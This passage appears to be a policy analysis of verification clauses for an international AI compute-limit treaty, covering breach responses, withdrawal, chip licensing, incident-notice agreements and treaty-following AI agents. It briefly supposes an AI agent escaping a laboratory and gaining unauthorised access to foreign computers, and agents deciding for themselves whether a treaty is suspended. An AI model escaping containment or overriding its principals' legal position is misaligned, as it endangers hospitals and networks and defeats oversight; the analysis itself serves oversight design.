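The agreement could also protect the duty until a technical body or council has decided whether B committed a breach. This works well when the evidence is uncertain. In 100 disputes that each rest on a single alarm like A's, about 54 of the accused would be innocent of hiding a prohibited run. If the body decided correctly, inspections would continue uninterrupted in those 54 cases. In the other 46, A could not close its sites in response until the body ruled.

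B may want the proceedings to drag on, since it can keep watching A until they end. A council on which B has a veto might never rule, which would make the temporary protection permanent. Even a court that is willing to rule can be slow. The court in The Hague ruled on India's suspension of the Indus treaty 16 months after India announced it. In 16 months, B's site could perform more than twice the operations that the cap allows.

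The ruling therefore needs a deadline, after which conditional protection lapses unless the other parties extend it. Urgent notices and challenge inspections should stay protected regardless of the ruling. Even if B is proven to have cheated, warning its hospitals will be just as important, and inspectors will still have to confirm that the cheating has stopped.

### Delivery to a neutral agency

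A could also stop sharing information with B but keep giving it to a neutral agency. This best answers the objection that a cheat keeps learning about its victims. The agency might tell every party only whether A remains below the cap. B would learn what it is entitled to know without seeing how A uses its chips, and C would lose little.

If a state does not trust the agency with the details, it could store its monitoring data under seal until the dispute ends, though the IAEA never got a complete record when Iran did this. A safer arrangement would use hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from a file and that change if the file changes. If the state gave the agency a hash of each day's data, the state could not alter the data later without detection.

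A hash would not stop A from deleting the data, so the agency should also hold an encrypted copy and C should hold the key. Neither the agency nor C could then read the data alone.

Storage should not be expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping the data from users' queries would add on the order of 0.01% to the cost of processing them. This assumes a month of storage, so a year-long dispute would cost about 12 times as much, still well under 1%. For sensitive data, such as medical records or government secrets, they suggest encrypted storage in the owner's own country. They also suggest storing only a random sample, which the verifier could choose from the hashes without seeing the data.

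As written, the MIRI draft would not allow this arrangement. If A and B were the United States and China, the draft's technical body would have to pass anything it received from A straight to B. The drafters would have to add an exception for disputes between the two.

Sealing the data until the dispute ends also prevents anyone from using it to learn that A has exceeded the cap in the meantime. Delivery to a trusted agency avoids this problem. Incident notices would be useless if sealed, so the agency must be able to open urgent ones immediately and forward them to everyone at risk, including B.

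## Drafting clauses for breach, withdrawal and return

Once drafters decide which duties to protect, they need wording that a government's lawyers cannot easily get around. The model clauses below are illustrative. No government has proposed them, and treaty lawyers would have to adapt them to the limits and inspections the parties accept.

### What existing drafts provide

The closest models are MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* and a related draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The MIRI draft is an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Neither draft bars a party from suspending verification after another party's breach or grants a right to do so. The general law on suspension and countermeasures would therefore apply.

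Under both drafts, a state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and give up its large chip clusters, but a state that suspended its duties under Article 60 would have to do neither. If state B hid a data centre, state A might be able to close its own sites to inspectors after about three months and keep all its chips.

The drafts differ in other ways that matter after a breach:

| | Draft published with the book | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
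|---|---|---|
| Bar on suspending verification | None | None |
| Council | 15 governments, including the UN Security Council's five permanent members | The United States and China at first |
| Approving a challenge inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Finding a violation | Majority | Apparently consensus |
| Who learns about declared training runs | The agency, unless it finds a violation | The technical body, the United States and China |
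| Amending the treaty | Any party can block an amendment | The council's members decide by consensus |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice | 12 months' notice |

The book's draft suits C better because B could not veto an inspection of its own site, and A and B could not amend the treaty without C's agreement. Its political weakness is that Washington and Beijing would have to accept majority decisions about their own data centres. MIRI also acknowledges that the people who wrote the draft are "not well-versed in international law".

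Treaties often say little about enforcement. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. Only about half provided for settling disputes, while most had an exit clause. The agreements often lacked formal punishments even where states had strong reasons to cheat. Koremenos argues that governments sometimes leave punishment informal on purpose, particularly when powerful members can impose it themselves. The United States and China may therefore see little need for written limits on retaliation, although a state like C needs them most.

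### Displacing the default rules

> *Illustrative wording.* A Party may respond to a breach of this Agreement only as this Agreement allows. No Party may suspend a protected duty, or withhold it as a countermeasure, because of a breach of this Agreement or any other obligation, or because circumstances have changed. If physical danger makes an inspection impossible, a Party may delay it only while the danger lasts, and shall offer another way to check the site.

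The clause rules out both suspension and countermeasures because, if it ruled out only suspension, A could refuse B's inspectors and call the refusal a countermeasure. A also could not suspend this clause along with the rest of the treaty, because Article 60 preserves any provision that the parties wrote to apply after a breach.

The words "any other obligation" cover disputes that begin outside the agreement. Without them, A would have to keep its data centres open to inspectors after B hid a site but could close them over a tariff dispute. The clause mentions changed circumstances because both Russia and India cited them when they stopped performing their treaties.

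Under the last sentence, a state can invoke events beyond its control only for the site in danger. After an air strike on one data centre, B could keep inspectors out of the ruins but would still have to admit them to its undamaged sites.

### Listing the protected duties

> *This wording is illustrative.* (1) Whatever another Party has done, each Party shall send urgent incident notices, admit challenge inspections and take part in dispute settlement. It shall not obstruct other Parties' national technical means or conceal sites from them. (2) For 90 days after a Party gives notice of a suspected breach, each Party shall also keep its declarations up to date, keep its monitoring devices recording and admit the agency's routine inspectors. The Parties outside the dispute may extend this period once, by majority vote, for up to 90 days. (3) No amendment may shorten this list without the consent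 of every Party.

A closed list is safer than a general phrase such as "all duties necessary for verification", because A and B would argue about what was necessary when they trusted each other least. The second paragraph protects only the agency's access, so A may still cut off B's access. A second notice about the same facts should not restart the 90 days, because B could then extend the period indefinitely by repeating one accusation.

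Paragraph 3 matters most for C. The amendment rule in Scher and colleagues' agreement would let the United States and China delete a protected duty for every party without asking the others.

### Responses in order of severity

A clause on responding to breaches could read: "The Parties may respond to a suspected breach as follows: (1) On credible information, they may request clarification and monitor the suspected Party more closely. (2) If that Party refuses an inspection or leaves a serious doubt unresolved, they may require case-by-case approval of its chip purchases and a refundable deposit. (3) If the panel finds a breach, they may suspend that Party's vote, stop selling it chips and impose other proportionate economic measures. (4) If the panel finds that the Party has exceeded the training cap, or will do so before milder measures can work, it may suspend the cap for all Parties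 up to a ceiling that inspectors can verify. No response releases a Party from a protected duty or authorises the use of force."

More severe responses require stronger proof, whereas neither MIRI draft ties the council's measures to a level of proof. Suspending the cap for everyone means that A doesn't break its promise to C, and the ceiling stops A and B from repeatedly outdoing each other.

Closer monitoring may have to start before the council can meet. In both MIRI drafts, the head of the technical body can change the training thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, and the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Drafters could let an agency order extra checks on B under the same conditions.

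Scher and colleagues would probably object to leaving out force, because they regard the threat of force as central to their agreement and argue that stating the threat openly makes it more effective. But a clause that authorised strikes on data centres would also give B a reason to keep inspectors away from them. The wording above leaves any right of self-defence to the UN Charter.

### Deadlines

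> *This wording is illustrative.* The accused Party shall explain within 10 days. If the accuser is not satisfied and requests an inspection, inspectors shall enter the site within 48 hours, unless three-quarters of the council, excluding both Parties, vote against it within 12 hours. The inspectors shall report within 30 days of the request, and the panel shall rule within a further 30 days. If the panel does not rule in time, the Parties may rely on general international law for every duty except those this Agreement protects.

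The whole procedure takes up to 70 days, during which B's site could perform 35% of the operations the cap allows. That leaves time to act before a prohibited run is complete.

Each missed deadline has a set consequence. If B does not respond, A can request an inspection, and if the council does not respond to that request, the inspection goes ahead. If the panel fails to rule, A regains its ordinary rights over unprotected duties, so a deadlock cannot leave A without a remedy. Panel members friendly to A might stall to bring this about, but A would still have to keep sending warnings and admitting challenge inspections.

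### Dispute settlement that outlasts the dispute

> *Illustrative wording.* The panel may decide any dispute about a breach, a response or a withdrawal, including whether it has jurisdiction. Its decisions bind a Party that has suspended a duty or left this Agreement, with respect to events before it left. The panel may send inspectors to either side's sites to gather evidence, and may proceed if a Party does not appear.

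Both MIRI drafts have a council of governments decide whether a violation has occurred, and neither provides for a court or panel. A separate panel costs more to set up, but it lets someone other than the parties' diplomats decide whether a suspension was valid.

International courts already treat dispute clauses as remaining in force when a treaty is suspended, but stating this in the agreement avoids months of argument. The power to send inspectors also protects some visits from countermeasures. India never appeared in the Indus case, so drafters should assume that an accused state may not appear.

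### A separate agreement on incidents

> *This illustrative wording is for a separate agreement.* Each Party shall require developers to tell it within 24 hours of learning that an AI system has gained unauthorised access to computers abroad or endangers life. The Party shall warn the agency and every State at risk within six hours of learning of the incident. This duty continues even if the Parties suspend or end any other agreement between them. A notice is not an admission of a breach.

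The duties in the two MIRI drafts would not cover an agent that escapes from a permitted system, so neither draft offers a ready-made model for that case. Both require a party that discovers a prohibited training run to report and stop it, and both provide channels for reporting accidental research discoveries.

Governments can also start with notices if they put them in a separate agreement, as the United States and Russia did for missile launches. Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical path on which the United States and China set up secure channels, exchange confidential information about dangerous systems and announce large training runs before they agree on any cap. The researchers also expect different parts of their draft to end up in different agreements.

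The two deadlines allow 30 hours between a developer's discovery and a foreign government's warning. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took at least 10 days.

B may fear that a notice will serve as evidence against it, so the last sentence removes part of that risk. But if inspectors find independent evidence of a prohibited run, the panel should still be able to consider that evidence, even if B gave notice of an accident during the run.

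The agreement also needs its own notice period for withdrawal. Otherwise, a government that left the main treaty might try to stop sending incident notices the same day.

### Lifting a response

> *Illustrative wording.* A response ends seven days after the agency certifies that the breach has stopped and that the Party in breach has made any reparation the panel ordered. The agency shall decide within 14 days of a request. The panel may keep additional inspections in place for up to a year.

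If lifting a response to a breach required unanimous agreement, any one government could keep it in place indefinitely, and the state in breach would have little reason to comply. Requiring unanimity to continue the response would let that state's closest ally end it immediately. Having a technical agency certify compliance avoids both problems, although both sides will then put pressure on the agency.

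The MIRI drafts require Protective Actions, such as an air campaign, to stop when the treaty's own bodies certify that the threat has ended, when the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed its chips, or when the attacking state decides that the danger has passed. Neither draft gives similar conditions for ending extra monitoring or sanctions such as a chip embargo, so B could not tell from the text what would end them.

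The agency should be able to certify on its best estimate. After a year without inspections, it may never be able to account for every chip, so requiring a complete record could make B's return impossible. The parties also have to decide what happens to any model that A trained while the cap was suspended. They could require A to run it only at inspected sites until they agree on a new cap.

### Withdrawal as a way around protection

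A state that cannot suspend a protected duty can still leave the treaty. Arms control treaties commonly allow this when a party "decides that extraordinary events, related to the subject matter" of the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. The departing state makes this judgement itself, so the condition restrains it politically more than legally. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a departing state to describe the events to the Security Council, while neither MIRI draft requires a statement of reasons.

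> *Illustrative wording.* A Party may withdraw on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the subject of this Agreement have jeopardised its supreme interests. It shall describe those events and perform all its duties until the notice period ends. If the panel has not ruled on an accusation against that Party by the end of the 12 months, the notice period shall continue until it rules, for up to six more months. Chips that the Party acquired under this Agreement shall remain under monitoring until the agency certifies their removal or destruction.

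The twelve-month notice period is longer than the 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it helps the other parties only if B keeps admitting inspectors throughout. In a year, B's hidden site could perform 1.8 × 10²⁷ operations, nearly twice the cap. The duty to keep carrying out the agreement therefore matters more than the length of the notice period.

Article XV of the agreement by Scher and colleagues requires a departing state to move its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to places that the council approves, or make them permanently inoperable, during the notice period. Scher and colleagues say these measures exceed anything they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses.

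The threat of losing its chips may deter a state from withdrawing, but it also gives a state that has already decided to leave, such as B, a reason to break the rules quietly and keep its chips instead of giving notice. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The procedure is also flawed, because if China or the United States gave notice, it would apparently keep its seat on the council for the next 12 months and could refuse to approve any destination for its own chips.

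They mention three stronger measures but leave them out of their text. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters that could permanently shut the clusters down. New chips could require continuing approval from several governments. Or the parties could build important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew from the agreement.

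A departing state would still be liable for earlier breaches because, under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, withdrawal does not cancel obligations that arose from performing the treaty before the withdrawal took effect. Under the draft, Protective Actions would also remain available against a state that has left, but that state could argue that its consent to them ended with its membership.

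### Safeguards that outlast an agreement

Drafters could reduce the reward for leaving an AI agreement by borrowing from older nuclear safeguards. Before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA usually applied safeguards to particular reactors and materials, often ones that a foreign supplier had provided. Under many of these agreements, inspections continue for as long as the supplied items, or material produced with them, remain in use, even if the agreement itself has expired. The later comprehensive agreements cover all of a country's nuclear material, but they are easier to end because they generally last only while the country belongs to the Treaty.

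The last sentence of the withdrawal clause applies the older approach to chips. If B bought 100,000 chips from A because B was a party, those chips would stay under monitoring after B left. The rule would not cover chips that B made itself, so it would restrain an importer far more than China. The parties would also need a contract or separate protocol that B could not end by leaving the main treaty.

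Even then, B might dispute the duty. When the US-India supply agreement for the Tarapur nuclear power station expired in 1993, the two governments disagreed about which obligations survived. Inspections continued, but they depended on India's willingness to sign a new safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which it did the following year.

### Keeping information flowing when a party ignores the clauses

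B may break even a protected duty, so the parties need sources of information that B cannot easily shut off.

National technical means need no cooperation from B. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. Such sites give off heat and need large power connections. Burying the cables would take a long time, and the digging would be visible to satellites. Finding a site with 1,000 chips is less certain, and one with fewer than 100 could be very hard to detect.

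How much this matters depends on the cap. At the speed assumed for B's site, 10,000 chips would need almost eight years to perform 10²⁷ operations, so the satellites would miss little of importance. The same chips would reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ in only three days. In either case, the main risk is that A sees a building but misjudges what is happening inside.

Resident inspectors live near a site and visit it continuously. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have ongoing access to the chips. B can expel them, but not secretly, so the expulsion warns the other parties. However, the inspectors may learn secrets, and a hostile government may threaten or detain them.

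Tamper-evident sensors can keep recording after the inspectors have gone. Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA's use of more than 1,400 cameras, 400 other sensors and 23,000 seals. B could still remove such devices, but would find it hard to hide the removal. Sensors also fail without tampering. If an agency had 1,000 sensors and each failed once in ten years, it would see about two innocent failures a week. A treaty should therefore give the host perhaps 48 hours to restore a sensor before the agency treats the outage as suspicious.

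Chips that stop working without verification are the strongest measure, because they remove the benefit of refusing it. Suppose each chip needs a new digital licence every 30 days and the agency issues licences only for sites it can inspect. If B expelled the inspectors, its declared data centres would stop within a month. In that time, a cluster the size of B's hidden site could perform at most 15% of the operations the cap allows. With 90-day licences, it could perform up to 45%.

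Aarne and Petrie argue that building shared rules into chips would also slow a withdrawal, because a government could leave only gradually, by making new chips without those rules. They also describe chips that lock themselves unless they can confirm they are near an approved server.

These controls could let one state disable a rival's economy or escape the rules through a hidden flaw. If changing the rules needed every state's signature, a state using such a flaw could also block the repair. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a security processor, with the chip locking if the two disagreed. They give the example of this raising overhead from 5% to 10%.

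They would also test one finished device in every 1,000, chosen at random. If someone had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. With 100 compromised devices, the chance falls to about 10%. The test is therefore better at preventing a large secret training run than at preventing the theft of a model, for which one compromised device might be enough.

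None of these chips would help soon. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, and replacing existing chips would take longer. B's hidden site might also contain only older chips without the devices.

### AI agents that follow treaties

Governments may one day use AI agents to perform some of these duties. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes agents that obey their government except when an instruction would break a designated treaty. Such an agent would consider only whether an action was lawful under the treaty's text, regardless of the penalties its government might face.

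Whether the agent would keep following a suspended treaty depends on whether it applies general treaty law as well as the treaty's text. An agent limited to the text might keep refusing to train above the cap after A had lawfully suspended the treaty. An agent that also applied general treaty law might decide for itself that B had committed a material breach. *Treaty-Following AI* predicts that governments will want agents that choose, among defensible readings, one that favours their own side. A's agents might then treat the treaty as suspended while B's treated it as fully in force.

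The article leaves withdrawal and derogation as open questions. It sees no problem for the agents in parties having different obligations, so long as each agent knows which provisions apply to its government. A public register could supply that information:

A clause could read: "An AI agent acting for a Party shall treat every duty as in force unless the agency's signed register records the duty as suspended or the Party as withdrawn. The register shall never record a protected duty as suspended."

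A signed register would also make the agents harder to deceive. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a pro-Russian network that published up to 10,000 articles a day, apparently to influence AI models, and reports tests in which leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. Someone could flood the internet with false reports that A had suspended its duties. To deceive agents that rely on a register, the attacker would have to break into the register itself, but a successful attack would affect every agent at once.

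The agents cannot replace inspectors. A government could change an agent's instructions or replace it, and other states would need access to the government's computers to find out. The proposal also focuses on agents that governments deploy, but private companies train many of the most capable models. According to the article, present-day agents are too brittle for the task. A more modest use would be to have an agent send urgent warnings automatically, so that an angry minister could not delay them.

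### From the alarm to restored compliance

Suppose that A, B and C have adopted these clauses. On 12 February 2030, B's hidden site begins a training run that uses half a percent of the cap each day.

| Date in 2030 | What happens | Share of the cap used |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | A's satellites detect the site. A notifies B and the agency, which starts the 90-day period. | 10% |
| 14 March | B replies that the site is a smelter. A finds a gap in B's chip records and requests an inspection. | 15% |
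| 16 March | C has not voted against the inspection. Inspectors enter and find about 143,000 AI chips. B stops the run. | 16% |
| 2 April | An agent escapes from a laboratory in A. A warns B and C within six hours, and their hospitals disconnect their networks. | 16% |
| 13 April | Inspectors report that the run used 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations and that B's officials knew about the site. | 16% |
| 13 May | The panel finds that B broke its duty to declare the site but did not exceed the cap. B loses its vote and can no longer buy chips from A and C. | 16% |
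| 24 June | B has declared the site, installed monitoring devices and paid the reparation. It asks for certification. | 16% |
| 8 July | The agency certifies that the breach has stopped. | 16% |
| 15 July | B regains its vote and its access to chips. Extra inspections continue for a year. | 16% |

The dispute lasts 133 days. If A had relied on Article 60 and B had not objected, A could normally have suspended its duties only from early June, three weeks after the panel's ruling in this version. A never gains a right to exceed the cap, because the inspectors show that B did not exceed it. The timetable is optimistic because it assumes that B co-operates once inspectors arrive.

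### If B refuses access and leaves

In the second version, the same run continues and B turns the inspectors away.

| Date | What happens | Share of the cap used |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March 2030 | B refuses entry, which is a breach that A can prove without seeing inside. A and C start approving chip sales to B case by case, and approve none. | 16% |
| 18 March | B gives 12 months' notice of withdrawal and expels the resident inspectors from its declared sites. | 17% |
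| 17 April | If B's declared chips need 30-day licences, they stop working. The hidden site has older chips and keeps running. | 32% |
| 13 May | The panel rules in B's absence. It finds that B is likely to exceed the cap by September and suspends the cap up to 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. | 45% |
| 2 June | C extends the 90-day period, so the agency's routine inspectors keep visiting A. | 55% |
| 31 August | The site could pass the cap. The extended period ends, but A and C agree to keep admitting the agency. | 100% |
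| 18 March 2031 | B's withdrawal takes effect. | About 200% |

No clause physically stops B from exceeding the cap, but A and C have 168 days between the refused inspection and the point when the site could exceed it. They can use that time to apply economic pressure or to prepare for a more capable rival, and throughout it each can confirm that the other is not secretly racing too. If A had closed its data centres to inspectors in March, C could not have ruled out that A was also racing.

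B also remains bound by the separate incident agreement unless it gives notice of withdrawal from that one too. B might ignore this duty, but it can still use the channel if it wants to explain an accident.

B might later ask to return. The agency would have to count B's chips again, estimate what B acquired during the gap and inspect the hidden site. A and C could require extra inspections for several years and ask B to keep its new model at a monitored facility. B would still have what it learned from training the model, so the three might have to negotiate a new cap before they could all accept the old inspections.
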